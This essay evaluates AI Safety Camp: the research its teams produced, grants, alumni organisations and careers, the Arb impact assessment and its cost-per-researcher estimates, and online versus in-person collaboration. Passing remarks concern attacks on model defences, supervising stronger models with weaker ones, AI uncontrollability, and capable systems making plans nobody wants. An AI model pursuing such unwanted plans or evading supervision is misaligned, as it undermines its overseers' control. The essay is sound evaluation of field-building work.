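Rosati returned for AISC10 with a project to extend the method to AI agents that keep learning from rewards over many steps. The team had already tried a simpler version of that problem in *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult*. The AISC10 project is one of the six missing from the list of outputs.

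### From a policy project to a standards organisation

An AISC8 team spent the spring of 2023 drafting text for technical standards to accompany the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies to manage the risks of AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care, but it leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. Once the EU formally adopts a standard, regulators presume that a company following it also meets the matching requirements of the law, so a vague standard would make even strict requirements easy to satisfy.

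The project became AI Standards Lab. In 2024 the Lab published a catalogue, free for standards writers to copy, of risks from general-purpose AI and measures for managing them. In a January 2025 comment on AI Safety Camp's funding page, Ariel Gil of the Lab wrote that without the camp the EU standards, then thought to be close to completion, "would be a lot weaker". The standards were still unfinished at the end of 2025.

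Gil is well placed to know what the Lab contributed but has an obvious interest in the answer. An outsider would struggle to tell which sentences came from the Lab, and whether someone else would have proposed them, because the relevant committees don't publish most of their working drafts.

Gil also argued more generally for starting this sort of work with volunteers. A neglected idea may look too speculative to a funder at first, but a volunteer team can produce some early results that make money easier to find. This project's history fits the argument well. The AISC8 entry in the organisers' list of grants, "Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI", is almost certainly the same project. It began with $10,000 and later received $584,000 from three larger funders.

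### Do language models update their beliefs consistently?

Sohaib Imran's team produced one of AISC10's clearest results. They asked whether larger language models change their minds more consistently when they see new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for doing this. For two competing claims, A and B, and a piece of evidence x,

log [P(A | x) / P(B | x)] − log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)].

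The left side is how far the evidence moves the odds between A and B. The right side is how much more likely the evidence is if A is true than if B is. Suppose a model starts with even odds and treats the evidence as four times as likely under A. It should then give A odds of four to one, or 80 percent. If it gives A only 60 percent, it has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researchers could measure both sides for the same model. They built a dataset for this and defined a "Bayesian Coherence Coefficient" to measure how well the two sides agree. Across five families of models, larger and more capable models were more coherent.

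A coherent model follows the theorem but may still reach a false conclusion if it badly misjudges how likely the evidence is under each claim. Model size, amount of training data and benchmark scores also tend to rise together, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters. The team tested only models trained to predict text, without the further training that turns them into assistants or agents. That training can considerably change the probabilities a model assigns.

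The finding still matters for safety because a system is easier to predict if its beliefs respond to evidence in an orderly way. Updating beliefs this way also makes a capable system better at planning, including at making plans that nobody wants.

All five team members worked on a question that was not in the lead's proposal, so the camp probably played a large part in the work. According to *AI Safety Camp 11*, one of them, Ihor Kendiukhov, led an AISC11 project on a different subject, the use of weaker but trusted models to supervise stronger ones.

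### Where the $1.4 million went

In its appeal for AISC11, AI Safety Camp told donors that projects begun at the camp had later received $1.4 million in grants. The individual grants total $1.378 million and went to 11 projects.

| Project | Edition | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI | AISC8 | $594,000 | 43% |
| AGI Inherent Non-Safety | AISC7 | $305,000 | 22% |
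| Modelling Cooperation | AISC3 | $240,000 | 17% |
| Modularity | AISC6 | $125,000 | 9% |
| Multi-Objective Alignment | AISC5 | $46,000 | 3% |
| Bounded Rationality | AISC1 | $30,000 | 2% |
| Five others | AISC4, 5, 6 and 9 | $38,000 | 3% |

The first nine editions had about 92 teams, so roughly one team in eight received a grant. The money averages $15,000 per team across all 92, but one project received 43 percent of it and the top three together received 83 percent. The median among the 11 funded projects was $30,000.

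More than half of the total, $715,000, came from one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AGI Inherent Non-Safety, the uncontrollability project that Remmelt Ellen helps lead, received $305,000 of the total. Donors who doubt its reasoning should probably subtract that amount before treating the total as evidence of quality.

Grants are also a poor guide to research influence. The coin experiment and representation noising led to two of the camp's most prominent papers, but neither is on the list. Grants also don't match the organisers' view of which editions went well. Modelling Cooperation, the third-largest recipient, began in Madrid at AISC3, which Ellen considers one of the two weakest editions.

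A grant is also a cost to the funder, and it becomes a benefit only if the work turns out well.

### Organisations with camp alumni

AI Safety Camp also told donors that alumni had founded 10 organisations. The list of alumni positions does include 10 organisations with at least one former participant among the founders, but for most of them it shows no other connection to the camp. The organisers trace only three to conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab. Of these, only AI Standards Lab clearly continued a camp project.

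AI Safety Support grew out of contacts among the organisers. JJ Hepburn took part in AISC3, helped organise AISC4 and then joined Linda Linsefors at AI Safety Support. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, has a weaker connection to the camp. Two of its founders, Lee Sharkey and Marius Hobbhahn, worked on AISC projects, but in different editions and on different subjects. The camp may have helped each of them without being the reason the company exists.

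### Why the usual measures of quality work badly

In the same appeal, AI Safety Camp named seven papers from its first nine editions. Three appeared in the main programs of leading machine learning conferences, two in journals and two at workshops. That is respectable for part-time teams, but the organisers chose which papers to name. Conference reviewers judge mainly whether work is new and sound, not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, and they never review output such as text for an EU standard.

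Citation counts include critical citations as well as approving ones. Qi and colleagues, for example, cited representation noising to show how easily it fails. Older papers have also had more time to collect citations, which puts everything from AISC10 at a disadvantage.

Votes on LessWrong are no better a measure. In AI Safety Camp's index, the two posts that first reported the coin experiments have 63 and 73 points, while the organisers' warning that the camp might soon close has 198.

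It is hard to say how much credit the camp deserves for these projects. A paper on reinforcement learning in "Newcomblike" environments, where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, began at the first camp in April 2018. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Lucius Bushnaq worked on the Modularity project for two more years after AISC6. Justin Shovelain, who wrote an essay connected to the first camp, estimated that the camp accounted for about a quarter of the work. Ellen thought Adam Shimi, whose AISC4 team wrote a series of posts on goal-directedness, would have written about as much without the camp.

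This kind of delay is normal. AI Safety Camp reported at the end of AISC5 that most teams were continuing their work. A count taken after four months, like the one for AISC10, will therefore miss some good results. A list compiled years later overstates what a three-month program produced, because it includes work that people did long afterwards, often with other funding.

### Do a few successes pay for the rest?

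Gil called the camp "hits based", meaning that a few successes justify many failures. At AISC11's minimum budget, a project cost $2,440 to organise. Adding $14,000 for the time of a five-person team, at $20 an hour, brings the total to $16,440. By this rough estimate, the successes among 92 teams would have to justify about $1.5 million.

If the coin experiment, representation noising and the standards work were the only strong results, each would have cost about $500,000. If one of the three would have happened anyway, the other two cost about $750,000 each. Both figures leave out the later work and grants, and any value in what the other teams learned or produced. The projects surely produced other useful results, so the cost per success is probably lower.

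Half a million dollars is a defensible price for research that gave the field its standard example of a failure researchers had only predicted, but it would be a high price for a defence that stopped working when someone reshuffled the data. The standards work could be worth far more than either if Gil is right about its effect, and very little if the committees would have written much the same text without it.

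The argument also holds only if nobody can spot the weak projects in advance. If an experienced reader can, the camp could drop those projects, keep the successes and spare the volunteers' time. Oliver Habryka evidently believed he could tell good teams from bad. Linsefors expects people to disagree about which projects are weak. If they do, a stricter filter might have removed one of the successes.

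The organisers could test whether reviewers can predict which projects will go well. They have the proposals from past editions, including the rejected ones, and they know what became of the accepted projects. They could ask several researchers who don't know the results to rank AISC10's proposals, and then check whether the projects that went well ranked near the top. This would be useful to know before the closer check of research assumptions that Ellen has promised donors, because that check will improve the camp's output only if reviewers can predict which assumptions will hold up.

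## Whether taking part changed careers

Linsefors considers what participants learn more important than what their projects produce, so a fair test of AI Safety Camp (AISC) has to follow people after an edition ends. In the most detailed attempt, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, published in January 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

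AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, $10,000 for it. Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni with friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers, Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, could comment on the report before Arb published it. A critic commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* cited the commissioning as a reason to doubt the assessment. The commissioning matters most where Arb had to judge, case by case, whose career the camp had plausibly changed. Arb named only two of the eight people it chose.

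### What Arb counted

Arb began with a formula adapted from theories of economic growth:

field productivity = number of researchers × effort × productivity × allocation.

Allocation means how well the field matches researchers to projects. Arb concentrated on the number of researchers because only that factor can grow without limit. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a 5 percent rise in any of the four factors raises the total by 5 percent, and a young field full of self-taught people is probably far below its maximum productivity. Arb also argued, more convincingly, that a program this short probably can't change effort, productivity or allocation for long, and that these are hard to measure anyway.

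Arb then looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6, which all ran online between 2020 and 2022. It found that 21 of them (20.8 percent) had published on AI only after the camp, not counting the camp project or any work that grew from it. Arb removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field and might easily have moved into safety without help. That left eight people (7.9 percent of the 101) who plausibly changed direction.

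Arb thought Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, was typical of the eight, and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, the most impressive. Both organisations do serious research, so the eight are not just people who once wrote a blog post. (The camp's own statistics show 91 participants in these editions, not 101. Arb may have included organisers, or people who won a place and never came. Dividing by 91 would give 8.8 percent, so the discrepancy hardly matters.)

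Publication is a rough proxy for a career, and using it can both overcount and undercount career changes. A first paper on AI counts even if it has nothing to do with safety. The rule can also miss someone who keeps working on a camp project for years, as Lucius Bushnaq did, or who goes into policy, where people often write consultation responses instead of papers. The second step would exclude an experienced machine learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, although few career changes would be more valuable.

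Arb also surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 answers, from about a tenth of them. Four respondents (16.7 percent) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, though the report gives this number as five elsewhere. Eight more described it as a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't answer, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Arb called this estimate conservative, but it still relies on four people's guesses about what they would have done without the camp.

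Arb considered 7.9 percent the most reasonable of these figures. It gave a 70 percent chance that the true rate would be between 5 and 10 percent if the camp continued unchanged. Holton wrote that he had expected nearly everyone to be on a path into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many people owed their position to the camp.

### The price of a new researcher

The cost per new researcher is the budget divided by the number of people converted. Arb assumed 100 participants a year and rounded the organisers' proposed budgets to $60,000 for a bare edition and $300,000 for one with full stipends. The table adds other conversion rates to Arb's two.

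| Share converted | Where the rate comes from | Cost each at $60,000 | Cost each at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Survey, counting no non-respondents | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 4% | Low end of the 95% interval for 8 of 101 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 5% | Arb's low estimate | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% | 8 of 101 | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | Arb's high estimate | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 15% | High end of the 95% interval | $4,000 | $20,000 |
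| 20.8% | 21 of 101 | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Arb's two estimates of the conversion rate and two budgets give four costs, from $6,000 to $60,000. Arb's summary quotes the middle two as a range, $12,000 to $30,000, and the organisers quoted the same range to donors. The $12,000 figure combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the $30,000 figure combines the large budget with the high rate. Leaving out the other two combinations would make sense if a better-funded edition converted more people, but Arb had no evidence on that.

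Eight is also a small number. For a share p observed among n people, a standard 95 percent interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 8/101, the interval runs from about 4 to 15 percent. The cost per new researcher could then be from $4,000 to $75,000. These ranges allow only for chance in who happened to attend, not for any errors in Arb's judgments about the eight.

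Arb also applied the conversion rate from three small editions to proposed budgets for a much bigger program. By the camp's records, those three editions cost about $24,000 altogether, excluding at least some of the organisers' pay. The estimate also leaves out participants' time. At 140 hours each and $20 an hour, 100 people's work is worth $280,000, which adds $28,000 to $56,000 per new researcher at Arb's conversion rates.

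Arb compared its result with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. It roughly calculated that the fund paid about $53,000 a year for someone to build up their skills and $80,000 a year for a working researcher. It then imagined a funder choosing between spending $80,000 on a year of an existing researcher's work and about $40,000 on creating a new researcher, and tentatively preferred the latter. The comparison depends on who pays the new researcher afterwards. If a university or company does, the original funder gets the later research for nothing. If the same funder does, it spends about $120,000 in total to create the researcher and pay for their first year of work.

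A commenter called Rocket corrected a step in this reasoning. If a funder can afford six projects and a newcomer proposes the best one, the project previously ranked sixth loses its funding, not the second-best. The newcomer therefore adds the difference in value between the new project and the one it displaced. Holton agreed with the correction, which makes strong newcomers look more valuable and average ones look less valuable. Arb had avoided judging which kind the camp produces.

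### Whether they would have come anyway

The assessment's biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety research camp are already more likely than most people to end up doing AI safety research. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner noted that participants were "already selected for being on a trajectory of increasing involvement". Eight of Arb's 24 respondents said they had begun moving into the field before the camp. Of the 101 people Arb tracked, 48 had published on AI or AI safety at some point, and 21 of them first did so after the camp.

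Research on ordinary job training shows why a comparison group matters. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), about 61 percent of the people who received formal training made what the study counts as a successful transition, compared with 58 percent of those without training. The training can explain at most a small part of the 61 percent, unless the trainees started out with worse prospects. Arb tried to remove people who would have succeeded anyway by filtering out those with prior research experience, but a person without research experience can still be determined to get some.

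Some participants also attend other programs, so the camp and those programs could each report the same person as a success. One commenter on Arb's report, jacquesthibs, left a job and spent four months building skills and working on an AISC project. The project's mentors spent much of their time in EleutherAI's online community, so he began doing the same, and this led him to take an introductory course. He then went through two rounds of MATS and received a grant for independent research.

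The numbers of researchers that each program produced can therefore add up to more than the number who exist. Suppose someone needs both the camp and MATS to become a researcher. Each program can correctly count that person as a full conversion, which makes two conversions for one researcher. If either program would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so neither can count a conversion even though together they produced a researcher. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each program adds over every order in which they could have arrived, and gives each half the credit in both cases. Calculating it requires knowing which case applies, and nobody knows that for jacquesthibs.

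This overlap isn't rare. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced more than 600 participants and alumni of nine later-stage fellowships, not including AISC, and found that over 10 percent did another fellowship afterwards.

Jan Kulveit objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as a single program. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the tracking data more than the survey, since all three tracked editions were online and more consistent. Those three still differed considerably, since one lasted ten days and the others several months, and mentors supplied the projects only in AISC6. None of them used the lead-run format that the camp has had since 2023, and by AISC9 admission was also much easier. Arb's 5 to 10 percent is an estimate for the camp "as is", but the camp had changed by the time Arb published it. Leech himself commented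 that the result probably didn't generalise.

### Conversion, acceleration and the pipeline

Ryan Kidd of MATS questioned whether conversion was the right measure. MATS believes that much of its effect comes from speeding up fellows who would otherwise have taken much longer to become competent. Training a researcher takes years, many people drop out, and apprentices learn much of what they need from mentors, who are scarce. Kidd thought that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically get a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered emails.

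Kidd also thought the field lacked mentoring more than money, so comparing the cost of a new researcher with an existing researcher's salary made little sense if the field can't have existing researchers without new ones. He sketched a pipeline in which people go from unknown talent to "informed" talent, who understand the problem, and then to "empowered" talent, who can develop solutions and get funding or a job. He proposed judging each program by how well it moves people through its stage.

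Linsefors accepted Kidd's account of what MATS fellows would otherwise have done but said it was very much the wrong one for AISC. She also rejected his pipeline diagram, because camp participants are at many different stages of their careers. She gave the example of a person who led a project one year and joined someone else's team the next. This looks like a step backwards on Kidd's diagram, but Linsefors saw it as someone contributing their skills to a project that could use them. She had no neater model to offer and suspected that any model as simple as Kidd's would be just as bad.

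She is right that the diagram leaves out a lot and makes programs look interchangeable when they help different people in different ways. But donors don't need to place people in a pipeline to ask what would have happened without the camp, whether the participant is a retired engineer or a 20-year-old student.

Kidd also pointed to the omission of research leadership. He believed the field was short of people who can plan and lead research, and several MATS alumni credited AISC or SPAR with teaching them to do this. Arb had counted only new researchers, and Holton agreed that leadership would be a good subject for a follow-up. Arb's data could hardly have shown whether the camp trained leaders, since it had no lead-run projects during the editions that Arb tracked.

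Alumni statements suggest that conversion and acceleration are two ends of one scale. JJ Hepburn told donors on AI Safety Camp's funding page that the camp probably got him into full-time work in the field at least 18 months sooner. Kai Williams didn't think he would have found another way in. Bushnaq, Arb's strongest example among the survey respondents, wrote on the same page that without AISC6 he would likely have found a job in AI safety a year or more later, and plausibly never. Bushnaq himself can't say whether the camp converted or accelerated him, so Arb probably couldn't have sorted people reliably from their publication lists.

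### Research years per million dollars

In the comments on Arb's report, Holton and Joel Becker tried to express the camp's effect in a common unit. Another commenter had pointed Holton to a model of field-building programs from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year. A year of a good research scientist's work counts as one, a research engineer's as a tenth, and later years count for less than earlier ones.

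Holton first assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000, the higher of Arb's two quoted figures, and contributes ten research years. At that rate, $1 million would buy 333 research years.

Becker answered that the model's default discount rate rules out ten. At 20 percent a year, each year is worth 0.8 times the one before, and even an endless career adds up to only

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

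Ten years of work come to (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / 0.2, or about 4.5. Holton accepted this. He also looked over the jobs that alumni had taken, guessed that half of the new researchers become scientists, and ignored the engineers. The new estimate was

333 × 0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 75 research years per $1 million.

He added that newcomers need time to get started. A three-year delay would multiply the result by 0.8³, or about one half, reducing it from 75 to 38. Using $12,000 per researcher instead of $30,000 would raise it from 75 to 188. The ends of the 95 percent interval for cost, $4,000 and $75,000, would give about 560 and 30. These inputs are too uncertain to rank AISC against a program that scores, say, 150.

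It is more useful for seeing how much Kidd's objection matters. On these assumptions a conversion is worth 4.5 research years, before any adjustment for the type of work. Bringing someone in a year early is worth about one, if they are just as productive in the extra year and still stop on the same date. If 8 of 100 participants convert, they add 36 research years. If another third arrive a year early, which is a generous reading of the eight "nudges" in Arb's survey, they add 33 more and nearly double the total. Leaving out acceleration could therefore understate the total by as much as counting people who would have come anyway overstates it.

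### Forty-three jobs

AI Safety Camp told donors in its AISC11 appeal that the program had led to 43 jobs in AI safety. The list that follows adds up to at least 57 positions: 29 jobs, one contract at Anthropic, at least 16 places as a founder, four scholarships and seven internships. The organisers may have left internships out of the 43 and counted some people only once who appear twice in the list. They warn that these are only the positions they know about. If 43 different people hold the 43 jobs, they make up about 11 percent of the roughly 400 participants in the first nine editions.

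The organisers found these positions partly by going through alumni's LinkedIn profiles, so "led to" is too strong. A profile can show that someone took part in 2021 and worked at Apollo Research in 2023, but not whether the camp was the reason. Six alumni worked at Apollo, two of them as founders, which is a high number for one young company. The camp may be good at preparing people for such work, or most people interested in this kind of research may have gone through one of the few programs that existed at the time.

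In Arb's survey, 14 of 20 respondents had mentioned their camp project in later applications, and two of these considered it crucial for getting grants or safety-related jobs. About 30 percent said the camp had greatly helped their career. The first figure is probably the survey's most reliable, because people usually know what they put in an application, but listing the project may not have helped them.

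The organisers object to jobs at companies building AGI, so they would subtract some of the 43. Their list includes a job at OpenAI, a job and two internships at DeepMind, and the Anthropic contract. Arb assumed that more AI safety research is good. It included Michael Pokorny, who went from Google to OpenAI's Superalignment team, among the alumni with successful careers, though it thought the camp had played a smaller part in his case. By the organisers' standard, his move did harm. A donor who shares their view of the companies would need to check either count name by name before using it.

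### What users of many resources said

AI Safety Camp has also told donors that it had the highest average usefulness rating in a survey by Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. The organisers did not commission this survey. In the summer of 2022, Filan asked people about two dozen ways to learn about alignment, including books, podcasts, courses and talks. Respondents rated those they had spent more than half an hour on, from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). The camp averaged 3.4, ahead of conversations with researchers at conferences (3.1) and a popular introductory course (3.0). Among people paid to do technical alignment research, it averaged 3.7.

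These high scores came from very few people. Filan also multiplied each average by the number of people who gave a rating. The camp's total among all respondents was at most 85, so at most 25 people rated it. Among paid researchers the total was at most 19, so the average of 3.7 came from at most five people.

The comparison is also uneven, because anyone can listen to a podcast for half an hour and find it dull, while a camp participant has applied, won a place and given up months of spare time. People who do that tend to value the experience, and those who left the field afterwards were unlikely to see the survey. When Filan asked paid researchers what they would recommend to newcomers, the camp came fifth, behind the introductory course, Robert Miles's videos, a book and another podcast. That doesn't contradict the high rating, because someone who valued the camp might still tell a beginner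 to read a book first.

### The second report

In January 2024 Linsefors said that Arb would produce a second report. She had asked Arb to interview the camp's most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and said the report would also cover people who had attended several programs. She made the request in response to a critic who argued that a few researchers account for most of the field's progress, so counting people misses what matters. Linsefors agreed that the most successful alumni matter a great deal, but was less certain how far they would have got without the camp.

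Arb doesn't appear to have published the second report. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on AI Safety Camp listed only the first in late 2024, and Holton's list of posts on LessWrong still showed no other report in May 2026. Holton had also hoped to repeat the analysis on AISC8, which was larger and used a single format, but there is no sign of that study either.

Later evidence from the camp consists of individual cases. AI Safety Camp says in its list of AISC10 results that some projects helped team members move into full-time AI safety work, but doesn't say how many. The appeal for the twelfth edition, on Ellen's Manifund page, relies on the camp's track record and testimonials and cites no new evaluation. One supporter of the appeal, Erik Leklem, had been on Ananthi Al Ramiah's AISC11 team and was leaving a US government career in national security and AI governance to work on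 AI safety full-time. He said the camp was a big part of what had further pushed him to do so. Because he had already worked on AI governance, the camp probably only sped up his move or led him to change employers.

Other programs have similar gaps. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78 percent of 72 responding alumni were working on alignment or control. Arb found that 17 of its 24 AISC respondents (71 percent) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. But 46 percent of MATS alumni responded, compared with about 10 percent of AISC alumni. If no nonrespondents worked in the field, the shares of all alumni who did would be 36 percent for MATS and 7 percent for AISC. Neither survey shows what alumni would have done without the program.

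ARENA is a London course that teaches machine learning skills for safety work. The report on its eighth round, held in May and June 2026, lists faster career transitions as one of the course's four aims. The report's headline result is that the 26 participants rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10, but they gave that rating far too early for anyone to know whether the course had changed their careers.

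### A study that could answer the question

AISC10 turned away more than half of its applicants, many of whom must have been nearly as good as those who got in. The camp could form a fair comparison group from such applicants. Each lead would choose most of the team as usual, then name two candidates who seemed equally suitable for the last spot and pick one by coin toss. Three years later, someone who didn't know who had been picked would look up both candidates from every pair and record when each began paid or full-time work on AI safety.

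The dates when people started working in AI safety would show whether the camp changed their careers or only sped them up. If it only sped them up, the winners will be ahead at first and the losers will catch up. If the gap never closes, the camp brought in people who would have stayed out. Some losers would go to SPAR or another program instead, which would narrow the gap, but the narrower gap is still the relevant one for donors, who want to know what the camp adds when those programs already exist.

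The difficulty is numbers. Suppose that 10 percent of the losers would enter the field within three years, and that the camp raises this by 8 points, close to Arb's estimate, to 18 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.08² ≈ 290 people.

A randomized trial with one coin toss per team would take AISC more than nine editions, at 31 teams per edition. SPAR, which had 136 projects in its spring round, could finish recruiting in three rounds, but the result would be about SPAR rather than AISC. A joint study could at least show whether remote part-time programs as a group change many careers.

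A less rigorous version could start now. The camp received 1,106 applications for AISC6, AISC8, AISC9 and AISC10. If organisers and leads kept their notes, a researcher could compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, using the same kind of public profiles that Arb searched. Leads may have noticed qualities they didn't write down, so some bias would remain. But the existing evidence has no comparison group, and this study could cost about as much as the first assessment, which was $10,000.

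*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026) examines Year Up United, an American job-training program that teaches much the same curriculum at every site. The program's effect on annual earnings was $1,955 larger at sites where its placement rate was 16 percentage points higher, which suggests that getting people into good jobs mattered more than the teaching alone. AISC doesn't place anyone, and its organisers told donors that salary funding was already scarcer in the field than newcomers. A follow-up should therefore ask former applicants whether they looked for work in AI safety and what stopped them. In Arb's data, a participant who learned a great deal but found no paid position would look the same as one who lost interest.

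## Online and in-person collaboration compared

MATS fellows and AISC team members do similar research, but the fellows work in person and full-time, while the team members work online in their spare time. MATS also has a much stricter selection process. If the fellows produce more, any of these three differences could be the reason.

Whether a program is online or in person doesn't determine its selectivity or schedule. AISC's in-person residential camps accepted 104 of 157 applicants, or 66 percent. TARA's Saturday course was in person and part-time. Apart's fellowship is remote and selective. AISC4 was online but lasted only ten days.

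### What each difference could change

When people work in the same room, a beginner can ask a neighbour a question that seems too trivial for a message, and the neighbour may notice that the beginner is stuck before the beginner asks. People who eat and walk together may also trust each other sooner, which makes it easier to say that an idea is bad.

Working full-time mainly makes it easier to concentrate. Participants in an AISC edition spread 140 hours over evenings and weekend afternoons, and they spend part of each session remembering where they left off. Spreading out the hours also lets a team wait two weeks for an expert's reply without losing much working time.

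An online argument about Jeremy Gillen's AISC8 team shows how easily people confuse hours worked with quality. A critic estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on a post the critic thought slightly weaker than one of their own, which had taken nine. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 because members worked about ten hours a week, and added that working part-time had been difficult. The team still took longer, but its members were beginners who spent much of that time learning the subject.

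Strict selection should give a team abler members who need less help, but their research won't necessarily be more original. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) analysed more than 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors produced more disruptive work, meaning work that later researchers cite without citing what came before it. This was especially true when the beginners worked with early-career colleagues or with coauthors who had disruptive records of their own. A typical AISC team has this mix of beginners and early-career colleagues. But the data include only teams that published, so they omit beginner-heavy teams that gave up partway through a project.

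Online programs are also open to people who can't travel. When American summer research programs closed during the pandemic, microbiologists set up a virtual one. *Mentoring across difference and distance* describes how it continued after the in-person programs returned, for students whose families, communities or finances kept them at home. AI safety researchers may also need a visa to join a fellowship in Berkeley or London. Even if a residential camp would be better, someone who can't attend may have to choose between an online team and no team.

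### How participants rated the camp

AI Safety Camp (AISC) has run both online and in-person editions, and has ratings for most of them. Scores in the table are out of 5 unless marked otherwise. The table omits AISC7, the invitation-only retreat of 2022, because the organisers did not send out a feedback form, and AISC10 because its entry repeats the scores from AISC9.

| Edition | Format | Forms returned | The camp overall | Would recommend it | Would ask someone on another team for help |
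|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | Ten days in person | 20 of 20 | 4.75 | Not asked | Not asked |
| AISC2 | Ten days in person | 21 of 27 | 4.76 | 4.71 | Not asked |
| AISC3 | Ten days in person | 25 of 28 | 4.46 | 4.58 | Not asked |
| AISC4 | Ten days online | 19 of 24 | 3.83 | 8.44 of 10 | 3.28 |
| AISC5 | Months online | 19 of 22 | 4.16 | 8.21 of 10 | 3.00 |
| AISC6 | Months online | 19 of 45 | 4.16 | 8.68 of 10 | 2.74 |
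| AISC8 | Months online | 34 of 65 | 3.88 | 7.56 of 10 | 2.50 |
| AISC9 | Months online | 44 of 122 | 4.05 | 8.30 of 10 | 2.50 |

The residential camps average 4.64 and the online editions 4.01, weighted by the number of forms. Every residential camp, even the Madrid camp, which Ellen ranks so low, scored higher than every online edition.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of meeting online. The organisers asked the first three groups how they felt about the camp and later groups how satisfied they were with it, which may have drawn less enthusiastic answers. The staff, the applicants and the way teams got their projects also changed. AISC4 took place in May 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic gave participants other reasons to be unhappy, and its organisers had improvised the online version. A ten-day trip with free meals and hikes is also more enjoyable than a weekly call, whether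 or not it produces better research.

Missing answers, by contrast, probably make the 0.63-point gap between residential and online participants look smaller than it is. Almost 90 percent of residential participants filled in the form, compared with at most about half of the online ones, and unhappy participants may have been less likely to reply.

A fairer comparison uses ratings from the same people in the same year, which rules out differences between years. Participants at each residential camp rated the online preparation separately from the ten days together. The preparation scored 3.59, 3.33 and 3.85 at the three camps, and the time together scored 4.50, 4.48 and 4.23. But the preparation was also part-time and took place while teams were still working out what to do, so the scores don't show how much of the gap was due to distance.

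As the camp grew, participants' willingness to ask someone on another team for help fell from 3.28 to 2.50 (last column of the table), while their willingness to ask a teammate stayed between 4.00 and 4.33. People evidently got to know their own teams over video but hardly met anyone else. The camp's size, rather than its online format, may be part of the reason, since AISC9 had 122 team members. There is no residential score for comparison.

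One alumnus thought the camp's main benefit had been a "hero licence", meaning encouragement to try and less doubt about whether one is allowed to. In a comment on Arb's assessment, this alumnus guessed that the effect is 20 times better in person. Perhaps a quarter of the alumnus's cohort needed this encouragement. The alumnus also suspected that people who need it should count for less, since research rewards independence.

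### Choosing a question

The best experiment on this stage is by Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries and paired them at random to work either face to face or by video. Each pair thought up product ideas and picked one to submit. The pairs in the same room had more ideas, and more creative ones, but the video pairs were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue.

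Because people were randomly assigned to meet in person or online, the difference can't come from keener or more capable people preferring to meet in person. Brucks thinks people are most creative when their attention wanders, and advises turning the camera off while generating ideas so that they can walk and look around. Meeting in person can also be distracting. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the researchers had to discard one group, engineers in Poland who met in a hotel conference room and were preoccupied with the coffee and cookies.

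The result matters less for AISC than it may seem. A research team needs only one good question, and Scientific American also reports that the two groups' final ideas did not differ in quality. Since AISC8, leads have written their proposals before they have a team, so members don't start by inventing projects together. Creativity over video matters more when the plan fails and the team needs a new one, as happened to Paul Bricman's team.

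It was more relevant to the early camps, where participants did choose their topics together. But they chose them on calls before meeting in person, and liked the process much better for the Las Palmas camp than for the Prague camp, so how well someone runs the calls apparently matters a good deal.

### Dividing the work

The largest studies of remote research use citations to measure how disruptive a paper is. Let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. Then

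D = (a − b) / (a + b + c).

A paper with a = 10, b = 30 and c = 60 has a D of −0.2 and counts as developing earlier work. If a were 30 and b were 10, D would be 0.2 and the paper would count as disruptive.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, calculated D for 20 million papers published between 1960 and 2020. The share with a D above zero fell from 28 percent for teams in one city to 22 percent for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. Most of that gap reflects other differences between the teams. After the researchers allowed for field, period, team size, experience and the individual authors, the share fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent. Remote papers also received more citations than local ones in their first five years, so other scientists evidently found them useful.

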